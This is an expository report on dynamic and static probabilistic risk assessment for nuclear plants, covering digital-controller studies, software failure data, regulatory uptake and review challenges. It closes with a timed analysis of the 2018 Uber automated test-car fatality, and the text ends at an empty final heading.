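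The program also exposed two possible design weaknesses that the plant's own hazard analysis had missed. One involved signals arriving with different delays, and the other involved both computers ending up in "tracking" mode at the same time. These are the most useful findings from either track, because engineers can investigate them without trusting any of the failure rates. Finding them required the software's source code but not a simulation of the plant's physics. Brookhaven noted that the source code may not be available to the NRC or its contractors.

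Brookhaven called its method traditional because the NRC had defined dynamic methods for this research as those that model how and when the controller and the plant interact. Brookhaven's model simulated the software and tracked the order of failures, so it was partly dynamic by the broader definition of dynamic PRA. The comparison was therefore mainly about whether to add the plant's physics.

### What the plant's physics added

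Brookhaven's program had no model of the plant, so it could not follow a sensor that drifts slowly while its readings still look plausible. Brookhaven also had to assume that the plant settled after each failure before the next occurred. It did not expect either limitation to affect the results much. Two independent failures within minutes of each other are unlikely in a year of operation, though this argument would not cover failures with a common cause.

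Brookhaven compared its results only roughly with those of the dynamic track. Its sequences appeared to include the main combinations that the dynamic models had found, except those involving mechanical faults such as a stuck valve. Brookhaven had left out such faults because a conventional PRA can easily add them. In the dynamic models, the computers and smaller controllers shared one power supply, which made its loss a major contributor. Brookhaven considered separate supplies more realistic.

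The probabilities were also hard to compare. Brookhaven's result is equivalent to about 10⁻⁴ per eight hours, which the lab described as the same order of magnitude as the dynamic results. The dynamic estimate for low water during the rise in power is about four times as high. That difference can't be attributed to timing, because the two tracks used different definitions of failure, different operating conditions and apparently different failure rates. Brookhaven had also excluded the stuck valve, which was the leading cause of failure in the dynamic models.

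The NRC's report on the traditional track concludes that the comparison gives no insight into the benefit of modelling the plant. Brookhaven found it "not clear" whether greater accuracy would justify the added complexity. Brookhaven expected dynamic methods to bring little improvement for protection systems, which shut a reactor down when a reading crosses a limit, because once such a system has acted, the plant's response no longer affects it.

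The two tracks could have been more conclusive if both had used the same definition of failure and the same failure rates. Brookhaven could then have added a simple plant model to its program and rerun the same sequences. Any sequence that changed from safe to failed, or the reverse, would have directly shown the effect of including the physics.

### The missing failure data

Neither track included realistic estimates of software failure. The dynamic team excluded errors in the design or specification of the software. Researchers at the University of Virginia injected faults into the controller's computers to see how many the system would detect, but this mainly measures how well a computer handles faults once they occur, not how often programmers have given it the wrong instructions.

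Brookhaven's model used placeholder rates for software failures, set arbitrarily low so that software would not obscure the contribution of hardware. For a software failure that disables both computers at once, it used 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, software would add 0.088 failures per year and more than double the total. Brookhaven reported that many risk analysts consider failures of this kind the most important risk in digital control systems, so the model effectively left out what may be the largest source of failures.

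The hardware data were weak too. Brookhaven's estimate for a microprocessor has an error factor of 16, which on the usual definition means that the 95th percentile is about 250 times the 5th. For failures shared by identical parts, Brookhaven borrowed a generic figure of 5% because it had none specific to digital equipment. It warned against using its model for regulatory decisions, and withheld the list of dominant failure sequences because the data behind it were so poor.

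The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent panel of experts, had anticipated this problem. The minutes of the NRC's *Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee on Digital Instrumentation & Control Systems* (2006) record doubts about both tracks before either had final results. George Apostolakis, who chaired the subcommittee, suggested that reviewing failure data was the most important part of the programme. He doubted that a failure rate could be meaningful for software and disputed the method for estimating the chance of hidden faults when tests had found none. He also questioned whether the details of a failure matter if the analyst already includes both high and low water. The researchers replied that dynamic modelling had its greatest effect on the probabilities. That defence is awkward because the missing data undermined the probabilities most.

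In 2007 Brookhaven invited six outside specialists to review the traditional track, without asking them to reach a consensus. The NRC's *Summary Report of the External Review Panel Meeting* names the members but attributes comments only by letter. Reviewer A thought that traditional methods might suffice for relatively simple safety systems, but that control systems definitely needed dynamic ones. Feedwater control has feedback loops and human operators, and the Three Mile Island accident began in a feedwater system that nobody had classified as safety-related. Reviewer B suggested that sophisticated methods might be unnecessary because good data did not exist, and proposed combining the best features of both approaches. Reviewer D argued that analysts cannot evaluate hardware and software separately without missing the interactions between them.

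Reviewer A is right that feedback can change the outcome. For example, the valve caused high water instead of low water. But the feedwater studies support Reviewer B on the probabilities. Neither track showed that adding the plant's physics changed a decision or the ranking of the controller's failures, and the unknown software failure rate could outweigh any difference between the two tracks.

### Digital systems in PRA since 2009

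When the advisory subcommittee met in 2006, some plants already included digital control systems in their PRAs, usually as a single "black box" component. The British plant Sizewell had a detailed model, but not a dynamic one. Static fault trees are still the usual approach. Analysts typically divide a digital system into modules and add basic events for software failures that affect several modules at once.

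The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised international comparisons of such models. In DIGMAP, which ran from 2017 to 2021, organisations from several countries independently built PRA models of the same simplified plant with digital safety systems. The models differed in their level of detail, and the participants had difficulty estimating the probabilities of software failures and common-cause failures, which Brookhaven had also left unresolved. The follow-up project, DIGMORE, uses a more realistic design, which can reveal connections between systems that a simple example leaves out but cannot supply the missing failure rates.

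Regulation has changed somewhat faster than the data have improved. In 2009 the NRC reviewed digital systems under fixed engineering rules, but in 2023 its commissioners agreed to let applicants use risk information when addressing common-cause failures in digital safety systems. This change gives analysts more reason to model these systems well, but it does not require a dynamic PRA.

### Why software is harder to count than pumps

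Analysts can estimate how often a pump will wear out and fail from the records of many similar pumps. Software does not wear out, but it can contain a mistake that goes unnoticed for years until the plant enters a condition the designers did not anticipate. Every computer running the same program may then fail together, so a backup computer with identical software offers little protection.

The available failure records fit this description. Brookhaven searched 22 years of event reports from American nuclear plants and found 130 software failures. It analysed 45 of the most recent in detail. In 31 of them, the software kept running but produced wrong results that were not evident. A watchdog timer that only checks whether a computer is still running would miss many of these failures. Errors in working out what the software was supposed to do caused 36% of the failures, and 29 of the 45 events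 involved some kind of dependent failure.

Brookhaven could not calculate a failure rate from the same records because it did not know how many systems had been running or for how long. Repairs also complicate the count. Apostolakis pointed out that engineers usually correct an error once they find it, so the software that failed is no longer the software in use.

Reviewer A proposed a way around this: estimate separately how often a dangerous condition occurs and how likely the software is to fail in it. Suppose a certain combination of plant conditions arises once in a thousand years. If engineers test the software a thousand times under varied versions of that combination without a failure, Reviewer A would put the risk at no more than about 10⁻⁶ per year. This is slightly optimistic, since a thousand successful tests only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below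 0.003, which gives a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The tests also have to represent the conditions the software will meet in use.

Dynamic models can help with this approach by identifying plant conditions that are hard for the software to handle, such as a valve sticking while the feedwater is slightly out of balance. Plant records can then show how often those conditions occur, and tests can show how the software responds.

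## Why regulators have hardly used dynamic results: review, expense and habit

The NRC paid for dynamic PRA research before and after the feedwater project. Siu mentions early grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later work at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California at Los Angeles. Yet when he wrote his draft opinion paper for the agency's staff around 2019, he knew of no current decision about a US plant that relied on the newer tools. In the paper, subtitled "Not If But When?", he still expects regulators to adopt them.

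Siu groups the obstacles as technical, economic and organisational. The hardest to overcome seem to be that static PRA already works well enough for most decisions and that nobody knows what reviewing a dynamic PRA would require.

### Where regulators already accept simulation

Siu names some exceptions. One is the part of a full PRA that estimates harm outside the plant by following radioactive material as the wind carries it away, which he counts as dynamic PRA. Such analyses played a role in the NRC's decision in the 1980s to let the Indian Point plant in New York State keep running. He also counts safety assessments of underground nuclear waste repositories as dynamic PRA. A few designers of advanced reactors have used dynamic methods too, in the early 1980s and more recently for ASTRID, a French sodium-cooled design. The ASTRID analysts considered the physics simple enough to model without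 a full plant simulator.

These cases all seem to lack a ready static alternative. An event tree is a poor way to describe a drifting cloud, and a new reactor design starts without a PRA.

Regulators also tolerate considerable disagreement between simulations of this kind. Dang and colleagues describe a recent exercise in which six organisations used six different codes to calculate the consequences of the same hypothetical release. The codes agreed well on how the material spread in unstable weather, but less well in stable weather, and the estimates of health risk varied most. Some of the variation arose because the teams interpreted the problem differently, and they needed three rounds of calculations to reduce it. Many countries nevertheless require such calculations as evidence that a plant meets their risk limits.

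### A static system that already works

For core damage, regulators can use static models instead. The NRC maintains 67 of them, covering every operating US plant, according to *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024). The models share conventions and failure data, so an analyst can move easily from one plant to another. Engineering societies write standards for PRAs, and outside experts check each plant's PRA against them. NRC reviewers can then concentrate on the parts that fell short of the standard and on the assumptions that matter most to the decision.

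Dynamic PRA had no such standard when Siu wrote. He argues that to justify their tools economically, developers must show that the tools improve decisions already informed by static results and that they take an acceptable amount of work. The comparisons of static and dynamic models for floods, pipe breaks and blackouts suggest that the improvement is hard to show, since a better static model could often have captured much of the difference.

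Siu also describes a "Catch 22" in funding. Sponsors who need results soon do not invest steadily in dynamic PRA, so universities develop it on very small budgets. The resulting academic demonstrations do not interest the sponsors, who also have to pay to maintain existing tools. Siu therefore considers it unfair to treat the lack of applications as proof that the methods are useless. He hoped that larger US Department of Energy projects would break the cycle. He cites the Spanish regulator CSN as a counterexample because it has worked with researchers at the Technical University of Madrid for many years. CSN proposed changes to emergency procedures based on its pipe-break simulations, which suggests that steady funding can produce practical results.

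He blames attitudes on both sides. He thinks developers should focus more on the problems decision-makers have and less on the technically hardest ones, and should specify and test their software as they would a product. He also thinks users of static PRA should learn more about simulation in other industries, where it is routine.

Static PRA once faced similar resistance. According to the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), critics attacked the first major reactor PRA, published in 1975, for its failure data, its treatment of common-cause failures and its reliance on expert judgement. Later PRAs took a lot of work for utilities to submit and for regulators to review, and there was no industry standard. The NRC did not adopt a formal policy on using PRA until 1995.

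The lack of a standard therefore need not stop regulators from using a method. But static PRA gave them an estimate of accident frequency that they could not easily get in any other way, while dynamic PRA mostly refines that estimate. Time alone may not overcome this disadvantage, since specialists held their first workshop on dynamic methods in the mid-1980s and regulators have still hardly used the results.

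Analysts also keep extending static methods to new problems. Siu suggests dynamic PRA for combined hazards, such as a storm that brings both wind and flooding. Dang and colleagues report that several countries have since modelled such combinations without new methods, although the number of accident sequences was sometimes hard to manage. These models may still miss the effects of timing, but they were good enough for the analysts to keep using familiar tools. LaChance, Bixler and colleagues (2008) note in *Advanced PRA Methods R&D Plan Assessment* that the NRC, too, had focused in previous years on making the best use of existing methods.

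Siu expects adoption for reasons he calls largely non-technical. New engineers learn simulation at university, researchers and students find dynamic PRA exciting, and many experts in static PRA are retiring. These are good reasons to expect more dynamic PRAs, but they do not show that decisions will improve. Siu thinks static analysis will remain better for some problems. He compares its users to an engineer with a slide rule, who can finish a calculation while a colleague waits for a spreadsheet program to update.

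### What a reviewer has to check

The reviewer of a static PRA can go through the list of minimal cut sets and check whether each one makes sense. A dynamic PRA may produce thousands of simulated accidents, and the reviewer has to decide whether the software simulated them properly and whether the analyst drew the right lessons from them. Siu's paper gives a set of cautions for this job. Most of the problems can be remedied, but doing so adds to the work.

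A physics model is valid only within a certain range of inputs. An analyst who knows little about an input should give it a wide probability distribution, so some runs will use values outside that range. If this happens in 1% of runs, and 0.1% of all runs end in core damage, every core-damage run could be invalid. The software should flag out-of-range values, and the analyst should report how many runs they affected and how those runs ended.

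Inputs that are each reasonable can also be impossible in combination. Friction in a pipe and heat transfer through its wall both depend on the same fluid's properties, so a program that draws the two values independently can simulate a fluid that does not exist. Drawing them from a joint distribution solves this but requires more data. Siu suspects that developers have not spent much time on the problem.

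Some runs never finish because the plant simulator gets stuck on a difficult calculation. Developers sometimes stop these runs and count them as failures. If 100 of 20,000 runs end in core damage and another 40 get stuck, this raises the estimated probability of core damage from 0.5% to 0.7%. An analyst can report both figures, since the result with every run finished must lie between them. Counting stuck runs as failures causes more trouble when ranking causes. If runs mostly get stuck when a relief valve is open, the valve will look more dangerous than it may be. Rerunning them with shorter time steps may show how they end.

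Rare events may never appear in the simulations. If a failure occurs in one accident in 100,000, there is an 82% chance that none of 20,000 random runs will include it. One remedy is importance sampling, which makes the failure more common in the simulation and then weights each run to correct for this. If the failure has a true probability *p* and the program simulates it with probability *q*, each run that includes it has a weight of *p*/*q*. With *q* set to 0.1, about 2,000 of the 20,000 runs include the failure, and each has a weight of 0.0001. Runs without it have a weight of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), or about 1.11. The estimated probability of core damage is the total weight of the core-damage runs divided by the number of runs.

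Importance sampling cannot help with events that the analyst left out of the model. Siu mentions a worker who stepped on a gas line to reach something higher up and broke it, causing an explosion and a fire. At another plant, operators shut down a reactor because they had lost contact with a diver inspecting the pipes of the reactor next door. A simulation could include either event only if an analyst had thought of it. Static PRA has an advantage because analysts estimate rates of common-cause failure from past events, including some with causes that nobody would have thought to model. Siu recommends searching incident records for other events that models omit.

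He also suggests that conditions in a slow accident may change so gradually that nobody feels a need to act, even though the crew seems to have plenty of time to respond.

Many dynamic PRAs save time by using a surrogate model, an approximation (such as a neural network) that developers fit to the results of a plant simulator. Siu expects that reviewers will often be unable to examine these models' inner workings and will have to compare inputs with outputs. A fair test uses simulator runs that the developers did not use for fitting. It should concentrate on accidents near the boundary between safety and damage, because a random selection will consist mostly of easy cases.

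Even when all the runs are sound, the reviewer needs to know which failures matter most. Static PRA software calculates importance measures for this from the minimal cut sets. In a dynamic analysis, an analyst can imitate some of these measures by adding up the core-damage runs that include a certain failure, or by repeating the simulation with that failure removed. But Siu points out that the usual measures do not cover influences that vary continuously, such as how long a battery lasts.

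Developers have turned to global sensitivity analysis for this, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the variation in the results. A common measure is

*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*),

where *X* is the input and *Y* is 1 if the core is damaged and 0 if it is not. Suppose that batteries are equally likely to have a short life or a long one, and that the core is damaged in 30% of accidents with short-lived batteries and 10% of the others. The overall probability of damage is 0.2, so Var(*Y*) is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The two conditional probabilities each differ from 0.2 by 0.1, so the numerator is 0.01 and *S* is only about 6%. Yet making every battery long-lived would halve the risk. The measure is correct, but it answers a different question from the one a plant owner would ask. Siu did not know whether such methods were ready for routine use or gave reviewers insights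 they could use.

Programs can also group accidents that developed in similar ways, so that the reviewer can study a few examples from each group. Siu warns that this may hide a rare but severe accident in a group of common, milder ones. A separate list of the most severe accidents would reduce that danger. Vivid output can also make a risk seem larger than it is. An animation of floodwater surging through a plant may make a greater impression than a worker's failure to reopen a valve after a test, even if the valve error is the bigger risk.

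Core-damage accidents are too rare to validate either dynamic or static PRA. Siu suggests that reviewers treat dynamic models much like plant simulators, which they accept for particular uses after comparing them with other codes and any available evidence. He also thinks reviewers need their own software to test "what if" questions, because small details may have large effects in a complicated simulation.

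### What the international working group found

WGRISK, the risk assessment group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), started a project on the future of dynamic PRA in 2019 (Röwekamp, Gordon and colleagues, 2022, *Recent Tasks of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Working Group WGRISK*). The group surveyed its members and then held a workshop at the NRC in November 2023, with 70 experts and 24 presentations (NEA, *Discussing dynamic probabilistic safety assessment and its role in risk-informed decision making*). The NEA's workshop announcement described the published case studies as mainly research-oriented (*International Workshop on Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*).

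WGRISK completed its report in 2025, and Dang and colleagues summarised it in July 2026. They report that working tools and new insights already exist, but that basing decisions on the results is difficult. Both the organisations that might submit a dynamic PRA and those that would review it see a significant hurdle in not knowing what resources a review would need, what criteria would apply or how long it would take.

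This uncertainty can cost more than the analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant change would save its owner $3 million a year and the dynamic PRA to support it would cost $500,000. If the unfamiliar method delays approval by a year, the owner loses $3 million, six times the cost of the analysis. The first applicant also helps the regulator work out criteria that later applicants can use for free, so each owner has a reason to wait for another to apply first.

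A pilot review would address this directly, especially if the owner did not have to pay for all of it. WGRISK recommends one, but only in the longer term. It is first preparing a benchmark exercise and an opinion paper on the state of dynamic PRA. The benchmark will focus on how analysts turn simulation output into conclusions, unlike the Maryland team's blackout case, which defines an accident for researchers to simulate. In their conference slides, Dang and colleagues list the opinion paper and the benchmark, with some guidance on good practice, as new tasks, but they do not list the pilot.

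### Recent moves at the NRC

Siu had asked the NRC to take modest steps: give staff time to follow the research, try existing tools on real problems, and take part in joint projects. The NRC has done much of this on a small scale. It hosted the WGRISK workshop, and Coyne reports that it completed a study of dynamic PRA that included literature surveys, workshops and a trial of one tool on a reactor problem. The study was part of a programme for small, forward-looking projects.

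The agency has since shown more interest in realistic PRA generally than in dynamic PRA. In September 2025, the NRC (2025) announced a two-day workshop on making PRA models more closely reflect the design, operation and real behavior of reactors. A government shutdown interrupted the workshop, which resumed and finished on 7 January 2026. The topics listed in the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* include operating experience, external hazards, human reliability and advanced reactors, but not dynamic PRA. Better data and less cautious assumptions can also make a static PRA more realistic.

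Rules for new reactors leave more room for other methods. The American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026) quotes the NRC's Part 53 licensing rule, which calls for a PRA "or other systematic risk evaluation". An applicant could read this as permission to use either a dynamic method or something simpler than a static PRA. Siu notes that a 2013 trial standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water explicitly allowed alternatives to event trees and fault trees if they met its other requirements. In August 2026, the NRC revised its *Regulatory Guide* (2026) on whether PRA results for such reactors are good enough to use, but again issued it for trial use only.

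The same month, the NRC asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which is meant to help staff review PRAs and other systematic risk evaluations. The guidance could remove some of the uncertainty that WGRISK identified, but only if the final version gives reviewers usable criteria for simulations.

### What a dynamic analysis costs

Siu gives no hours or prices, and the published comparisons of static and dynamic PRA say much more about the results than about the work behind them. The main items are nevertheless clear:

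| Item | Main work | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Model building | Linking models of equipment, plant physics and crew | No hours or costs; one engineer built a simple model in 1986 |
| Data | Estimating failure rates, repair times and crew responses | None |
| Computing | Running the plant simulator | 20,000 runs in the Idaho blackout study |
| Validation | Testing the software and the model of the plant | None |
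| Review | Checking inputs, runs and conclusions | None; WGRISK calls the resources uncertain |
| Upkeep | Updating the model when the plant or the data change | None for dynamic models |

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate and may be one of the smallest. If each of the 20,000 Idaho runs took an hour and a processor-hour cost ten cents, the runs would cost $2,000, the same as 20 hours of an analyst's time at $100 an hour. The two million runs that crude sampling might need for a rarer accident would cost $200,000. More efficient sampling saves most of that money, but the analyst then has to explain the method to a reviewer.

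People are likely to cost more, because a full dynamic PRA needs specialists in plant physics, equipment and crew behavior, and their models have to fit together. It also needs inputs that a static PRA can often do without, such as how long a crew takes to complete each step. Some of these inputs, such as what operators believed at a particular moment, cannot be observed directly.

Real incidents can supply some of this information. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater in 1985, the operators did not start bleed-and-feed cooling as their procedures directed. They did not want to contaminate the containment building, and they believed, correctly, that they could restore feedwater in time. A static PRA might include this only as an omitted action. A dynamic model can use the operators' reasons and timing, but someone has to extract both from the records.

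The NRC's static models give an idea of how much work upkeep takes. Coyne reports that the agency was updating six of them a year and planned to increase this to twelve. Updating all 67 takes about 11 years at the first rate and more than five at the second. The owner of a dynamic model would also have to update a simulator model of the plant, crew timings and perhaps a surrogate. The owner would probably have to maintain the static model too, for the decisions that already rely on it.

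The costs of even conventional PRA are poorly documented. The NRC has been carrying out an unusually broad PRA of one site, covering the sequence from faults in the reactor and the stored fuel to harm to the public. Coyne says that nearly 100 NRC staff have worked on it, along with national laboratories and contractors. One aim was to learn what such a study costs, but other priorities delayed the work, and the agency sometimes put staff training ahead of speed. The head count is therefore a poor basis for estimating the hours an experienced team would need, and an even poorer one for estimating the cost of a dynamic PRA.

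Without such figures, it is hard to justify a general claim that dynamic PRA is too expensive, or that it pays for itself.

### Simulation without plant physics

Some time-dependent problems can be analysed without a plant simulator. US plants keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies under a programme called FLEX, and Siu considers this equipment a natural subject for dynamic analysis. To use it, workers have to do several jobs outside the control room, some in sequence and some at the same time.

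Suppose a crew has 90 minutes to fetch a pump, lay a hose and connect them. Fetching the pump and laying the hose each take either 30 or 60 minutes, with equal probability, and connecting them takes 20. Two teams working in parallel need at most 80 minutes, so they always finish in time. One team doing the jobs in turn needs 80, 110 or 140 minutes, and misses the deadline three times out of four. A static tree that gives each job its own probability of success could easily miss this difference. The simulation can capture it with only a list of tasks, their durations and the number of workers. Naval engineers have used similar simulations to decide how many sailors a new warship needs.

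Storm preparations are another candidate. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew reached the Turkey Point plant in Florida two hours earlier than first expected. High winds began about an hour after one reactor had reached hot shutdown and an hour before the other did. Siu suggests that the shutdown could have been much harder if staff had started preparing later, since some of the work was outdoors. Planners could simulate different arrival times to see how early to begin preparing. Always shutting down very early is not ideal, because the region may need the electricity during the emergency.

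Software can make dynamic models easier for existing PRA teams to build. *EMRALD, Dynamic PRA for the Traditional Modeler* (Prescott, Smith and Vang, 2018) presents a tool from Idaho National Laboratory for analysts used to event trees and fault trees.

These models still need a deadline as input, usually from a few runs of a plant simulator. They also cannot reveal unexpected physical behavior, which CSN's pipe-break simulations did. An owner that needs to account for the physics can use simulations to correct its static tree, as the Zion analysts did, and submit the corrected tree for review. Reviewers then have to check the simulations behind the new deadlines, but not an entire dynamic PRA.

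### A classifier in place of the plant simulator

Surrogates keep some of the physics while avoiding most of the simulator runs. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DynaScen Framework for Dynamic PSA*, describe a system from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute that can classify up to 100 million simulated accidents within minutes. It works in three stages:

1. The program draws random failures and times for equipment and crew actions, using the plant's static PRA and a file of timing data.
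2. A neural network, which the developers trained on a selection of runs of the plant simulator MAAP5, predicts whether each accident damages the core. A set of fixed rules based on engineering judgement and earlier simulations makes the same decision separately.
3. The program assigns each accident to the matching sequence in the static event tree, so that an analyst can compare the static and dynamic results line by line.

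The third stage helps with review, because it presents the results in a form that PRA specialists already know. But the first full comparison, for a station blackout, exposed a serious weakness in the second:

| Method | Conditional core damage probability | Change from the static PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Static PRA | 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Dynamic, with fixed rules | 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ | −4% |
| Dynamic, with neural network | 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ | +163% |

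The rules and the network classified the same 100 million accidents. The probabilities correspond to about 263 core-damage accidents under the rules and 722 under the network. That net difference of 459, fewer than five in a million accidents, nearly tripled the estimated risk. A classifier that correctly labels 99.999% of safe accidents would still mislabel about 1,000 of them as core damage, more than either method's total. Park and colleagues acknowledge that small classification errors have large effects when core damage is this rare, but they do not establish which estimate is closer to the truth.

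The problem nearly disappears when damage is common. Park and colleagues also ran 10 million accidents with artificially high failure probabilities, to look for differences from the static tree. The static probability of core damage was 0.733, compared with 0.656 under the rules and 0.646 under the network. In one sequence that the static tree counts as core damage, the core survived if the backup feedwater system ran for at least 15 hours before failing, even when power took more than nine hours to return. An analyst can check a finding like this with a few runs of the plant simulator, whatever the network's error rate.

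The dynamic analysis also found some accidents that were wrongly classed as safe in the static tree, but most of these findings came from different inputs. Park and colleagues assumed higher probabilities of human error and a stricter limit on how long a steam-driven pump can run without a new power supply. Analysts could make both changes directly in the static tree.

For the realistic case, the developers could check for false alarms by running the plant simulator on all 722 accidents that the network labelled as core damage. At an hour each, this would take about a month on one processor. Missed accidents are a bigger problem because they are hidden among the nearly 100 million that the network labelled safe. If one in a million of these actually led to core damage, the estimate would be too low by 10⁻⁶, more than a third of the static figure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate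 is below one in a million, the developers would have to simulate three million randomly chosen accidents and find no misses. It would be more practical to test accidents close to the network's boundary and those on which the network and the rules disagree, but that cannot rule out misses elsewhere.

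## The 2018 Uber test-car collision: an AI failure decided within seconds

Reactor accidents usually give a crew minutes or hours to respond. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, less than six seconds after its sensors first detected her. Uber later changed the software, so the case is historical, but its public record is unusually complete. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events to a fraction of a second.

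The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m., the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
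| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified as a vehicle; predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle; predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified as a bicycle; predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle; predicted to travel along the next lane |
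| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified as unknown, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassified as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; a warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

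The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the typical goal of that kind of object, such as following a lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's previous positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also never assigned the goal of "crossing the road" to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

When the system found that avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or an increase in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within those limits still could not prevent the collision, the system did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added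 the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

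### An event tree with a misleading success

A simple static event tree for this accident might ask four questions:

| Question | Answer in Tempe | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system detect the pedestrian? | Yes | 5.6 |
| Does it recognise a collision course? | Yes | 1.2 |
| Does it brake hard? | No | – |
| Does the operator take over? | Yes | 0.02 |

If the tree treats the operator as a backup for the brakes, this path ends in "collision avoided", but she took over only when the car was about a foot from the pedestrian. The tree also counts detection as a success, although the system did not correctly predict the pedestrian's path until it was too late.

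A competent analyst would put a deadline in the success criterion and ask whether the system recognised the danger early enough to brake. For example, *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) includes a missed deadline as a separate event in its fault-tree analysis. But the analyst still has to work out the deadline and how often the system would miss it.

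### When braking would still have worked

A car travelling at speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Police tests found that this car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, while braking on that road. It would have needed 73 feet to stop from 44.8 mph.

Under the software's limits, the car needed much more distance to stop, about 138 feet. It would cover about 84 feet during the 1.4 seconds that braking took to build up to 7 metres per second squared, then another 54 feet before stopping.

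The table compares these requirements with the distance to the point of impact, calculated by adding up the recorded speeds. The calculated distances are up to 3% higher than the two that the NTSB gives.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left (feet) | Needed with full braking | Needed within the software's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 360 | 71 | 136 |
| 3.9 | 249 | 73 | 138 |
| 2.5 | 157 | 72 | 137 |
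| 1.5 | 92 | 70 | 133 |
| 1.2 | 73 | 68 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 60 | 117 |

The software could have stopped the car in time within its own limits if braking had begun at least about 2.2 seconds before impact, while full braking could have begun as late as about 1.1 seconds before. The system recognised the collision course between those two deadlines, when full braking would have stopped the car about five feet short of the pedestrian if the brakes had worked instantly. If they had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph instead of 39. By the end of the one-second delay, full braking would have reduced the impact speed by only about 3 mph.

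The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to its limits, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking no later than 3.5 seconds after the first detection, or 2.1 seconds before impact. It apparently subtracted the car's stopping time from the time between detection and impact. But a car travels only half as far while braking to a stop as it would in the same time at constant speed, so the real deadline was about a second later.

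The car did not have to stop to avoid the pedestrian, because slowing down could have given her time to get out of its path. The XC90's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how it would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

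### What a timed model adds to the probability

Once the deadline is known, the calculation can be static. The probability of a collision is roughly the probability that the system recognises the danger too late, multiplied by the probability that the operator then also reacts too late. Both are ordinary branch probabilities, but timing makes them hard to estimate.

A classifier should be judged by when its errors occur as well as by the usual measure, the share of labels it gets right. Suppose a system labels an object ten times a second for four seconds and gets four of the 40 labels wrong. If the errors all come at the start, it has 3.6 seconds of unbroken tracking history. If they are evenly spaced, and every change of label erases the history, it never has more than about 0.8 seconds. The accuracy is 90% in both cases, but perhaps only the first leaves enough history to show that someone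 is crossing the road.

Timing also matters for the operator. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving, but using 0.34 as her failure probability would ignore how long each glance lasted, and a short glance might still have left her time to brake. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and only seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

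*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a timed model of automated driving that distinguishes between hazards the car detects on time, detects late and overlooks. In the combined tests, the accident probability depended almost entirely on how often the car responded wrongly to hazards it had detected on time. Changing the assumptions about late detection made almost no difference. However, those tests assumed that the car initially overlooked at most one hazard in 10,000, which the paper calls very optimistic.

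Their model also assumes that the car overlooks a hazard for 0.8 seconds on average during fast driving between intersections. In Tempe, the car recognized that it was on a collision course 4.4 seconds after the first detection. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.8 seconds, only about 0.4% of them last that long. But the software's rules could have made long delays common whenever someone pushed a bicycle across the road. A timed model would have underestimated this risk unless its developers already knew about the rules or had measured the delays they caused.

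### Would simulation have found the flaws?

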